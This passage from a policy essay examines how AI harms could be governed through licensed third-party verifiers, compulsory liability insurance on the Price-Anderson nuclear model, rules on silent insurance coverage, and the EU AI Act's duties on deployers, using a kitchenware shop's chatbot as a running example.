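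A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk of a burn from a shop's chatbot would not qualify. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). So even if Congress passed it, deployers' duties would still come from their contracts, insurers and the states.

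### Whether a paid verifier can be strict

Weil objects to letting AI developers choose and pay their own verifiers, citing the history of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid these agencies, which competed by being lenient. Weil expects AI developers to shop for lenient verifiers in the same way.

Supporters reply that the government would license the verifiers and could take a licence away. Fathom makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, which it praises for holding both AI companies and verifiers to one public standard. The measures also have independence rules, although companies could still choose who checked them. In Ohio, an applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. Members of the council that advises the attorney general could not own shares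 in AI companies, except through funds, and could not work for an AI company or a verifier for a year after leaving. Under the FRONTIER Act, a senior official at the verifier would have to certify in each report that it had no conflict of interest, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent.

Weil answers that a government would need technical expertise to spot a lenient verifier, and that verifiers were hired because the government lacked that expertise.

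The threat of losing a licence should deter leniency more in verifiers with many small clients than in those with a few large ones. Suppose a verifier checks 100 shops' chatbots for $20,000 each per year. It may lose $20,000 by failing a shop that deserves to fail, but it could lose all $2 million in yearly fees if it passes the shop and the government finds out. Leniency then pays only if the chance of being caught is below 1%. For a verifier with five frontier developers as clients, each paying $10 million, failing one would cost a fifth of its income, so leniency pays if the chance of being caught is below 20%. A reputation for strictness could also drive away other clients, which would raise both thresholds. Weil's objection is therefore strongest for the few large developers and weaker for ordinary deployers.

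Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. This partly avoids the need for expertise, since anyone can recognise a harm such as a burn. But the rule is very harsh. If a verifier has approved 200 good chatbots, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing such a harm, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 87%. The attorney general could let the verifier fix the problem first, but a verifier that could lose its business over one accident might refuse to check anything risky.

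Connecticut's commissioner may revoke an approval over such a harm only if the harm reflects a "material deficiency" in the verifier's methods. This rule is fairer, but it requires someone at the Department of Consumer Protection to judge whether the methods were deficient, which raises Weil's problem again.

The FRONTIER Act would weaken the incentive in another way. A licensed verifier that wrongly passed a model would be immune from lawsuits over the resulting catastrophe, even if it had been careless. The only exception would be for people who could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess the most dangerous models, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them.

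A verifier can be reliable even when the companies it tests pay for the testing, as manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a lamp are usually the ones it could burn, so they look for a mark they trust. It could also work for the shop's customers if they learned to look for such a mark. But the mark would not protect the rival that the chatbot defamed, because the rival never chose to use the chatbot.

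Even an honest verifier may not know what to measure, and insurers have the same difficulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. A policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year, with the premium changing as the business changed. A new assessment would be needed for a new frontier training run, the release of a model for anyone to download, or a finding that a model could do more than the insurer had assumed, but not for ordinary model updates. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. Weil also wants developers to bear part of each loss, so that they stay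 careful. He suggests that Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to connect its verifiers to insurers.

Critics doubt that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage.

Trout's mandate for the few leading developers would bar them from meeting its $2 billion requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer owns. Suppose a developer pays its captive $150 million a year. If nothing goes wrong, the profit returns to the developer. If the captive doubled the premium because of a safety problem, the developer would only be moving more money between its own accounts, whereas the same increase from an outside insurer would cost it another $150 million.

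A captive insurer that actually held $2 billion could still pay victims. A mandate without Trout's ban could therefore provide compensation, one purpose of insurance, without the outside scrutiny that makes insurers useful as regulators.

Connecticut's pilot, Ohio's bill and the FRONTIER Act do not require anyone to buy insurance. The nearest American precedent for a mandate on ordinary deployers is car insurance. CSIS notes that Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927 and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Drivers pose similar risks, so a legislature can set one minimum for nearly all of them. But a sum that would cover any likely claim against the kitchenware shop could be far too little for a company that screens job applicants across the country.

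#### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers had no record of accidents at commercial reactors. Private insurers offered about $60 million of coverage per plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with contributions from the industry. The operator of a large reactor now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Above that total, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

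The act shows that private insurers will cover a new and frightening technology if the law limits how much they can lose, and that a government can make competitors share the cost of one another's accidents. Weil proposes a similar rule for AI, under which every frontier developer would owe a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused.

The nuclear example does not show that insurance made reactors safe. Federal regulators license and inspect every plant, so the insurers' influence is hard to separate from theirs. The industry-funded layer of coverage has never paid a claim, because private insurance covered the roughly $71 million in claims and legal expenses from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The cap on liability also means that operators don't face the full cost of the worst accidents, the gap that Trout and Weil want insurance to close.

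Sharing losses can also make each company less careful. Suppose ten AI developers share catastrophe losses equally, and one of them could spend $30 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the average yearly loss by $100 million. If it bore the loss alone, it would buy the safeguard. Under the shared scheme it would save only $10 million, so it wouldn't. The safeguard would save the other nine $90 million, so they would want to force the company to buy it, but they would need the power to inspect the company. American reactor operators created that power after Three Mile Island by setting up an institute that inspects and rates their plants. An AI law that copied the shared payments without the inspections might leave the developers less careful than before.

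Some losses are too large for any such scheme. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. For risks of that size, he suggests punitive damages after near misses, since no court could collect the money after a catastrophe. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson, but to introduce it in stages.

Few deployers could cause losses on this scale, so the nuclear model is mostly relevant to the vendors that supply them. A government backstop could still help deployers indirectly. If it covered the losses from one defect in a widely used model, an insurer covering thousands of deployers that use that model would have less reason to exclude them all.

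### Rules for the insurance market

Governments and market authorities can also change the policies that deployers already buy, without making anyone buy more.

One rule would require insurers to state whether a policy covers AI losses. In 2019, Lloyd's of London required its underwriters to do this for cyber losses by either expressly covering or excluding them. The rule took effect for property policies in January 2020 and for other types in stages until 2021. Many underwriters complied by adding exclusions.

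An equivalent rule for AI would end silent coverage. The kitchenware shop would learn at renewal, rather than after the customer's burn, whether its liability policy covered the chatbot, and could then look for other cover or switch the chatbot off. But the rule could also speed up the insurers' retreat, because an underwriter who had to choose between promising to cover an unfamiliar risk and excluding it would often exclude it. A policy that the shop wrongly believed covered its chatbot might be worse than none, since the shop would feel safe. But the rule would also remove vague policies that a court would have read in the shop's favour, and those are better than no cover.

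CSIS proposes that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners convene a working group on exclusions before insurers settle on a second generation of forms. The association issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, but it covers only insurers' own use of the technology, such as in handling claims.

Besides slowing exclusions down, the group could ask ISO for a version of CG 40 47, its broadest generative AI exclusion, that restores cover for a chatbot an outside tester has checked in the past three months. Insurers could choose whether to use it. Because it would be a standard filed form, a single shop with no bargaining power might be offered the kind of deal a large retailer can negotiate.

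Better incident reports would help insurers decide which conditions to include, but the FRONTIER Act would give them little useful information. It would require frontier developers to report events such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. A deployer whose chatbot injured one person would not have to report the injury. The government's yearly summaries, which would start in 2028, would be anonymous.

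Verifiers' reports could be more useful to an insurer. In Ohio, each verifier would have to report every year on the combined results of its assessments, the fixes it had ordered and whether companies had made them. The state would publish redacted versions. If the reports showed that chatbots with spending limits failed far less often than others, an insurer could make a spending limit a condition without waiting for claims. But the reports would cover only companies that had volunteered for verification, which are probably more careful than most.

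### Direct duties on deployers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on deployers rather than through an insurer or a vendor. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for choosing job applicants and for judging whether a person can repay a loan. Lawmakers postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

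A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also report serious incidents and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Several of these duties resemble coverage conditions, but a company can't escape them by going without insurance. Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if nobody has sued. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with €20 million in turnover would pay at most €600,000.

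The American measures and the EU duties cover different harms:

| Harm | Ohio's bill | FRONTIER Act | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot gives advice that burns a customer | Yes, if verified for that risk | No | No |
| A writing assistant copies song lyrics | Probably not | No | No |
| A hiring tool turns away older applicants | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A lender's tool refuses good applicants | Probably not | No | Yes |

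The EU duties can complement private conditions. They cover the hiring tool and the lender's tool, where insurers have the least reason to act, but not the copied lyrics, for which vendors have already written detailed conditions.

Direct rules are hard to enforce because public inspectors can visit only a small share of deployers. Ten inspectors who each examine 50 systems a year would need 20 years to examine 10,000. If an inspector always caught a missing safeguard, a company without one would face a 5% chance of a fine each year. Even the maximum fine would cost the firm with €20 million in turnover an average of €30,000 a year, so it would have little financial reason to spend €50,000 on human oversight. An insurer that already checked the system at each renewal could fill part of the gap in inspections.

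The EU rules would also give insurers better evidence, because deployers would have to keep logs. But the required six months is a short time to keep them. An applicant may learn a year later why the hiring tool rejected her, after the company has lawfully deleted the record, so an insurer might still require a longer period as a condition of coverage.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on much weaker pressure. The AI companies that signed it voluntarily committed to outside audits, among other measures. No statute backs the accord, so a company that dropped its auditor would face bad publicity, and perhaps a claim that it had deceived the public, but no fixed penalty. The accord also covers only the companies that build the models, not the shops and agencies that use them. Insurers could give the audits more force by covering a deployer only if its vendor had passed one. A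 vendor that skipped its audit would then risk losing every customer that needed the insurance.
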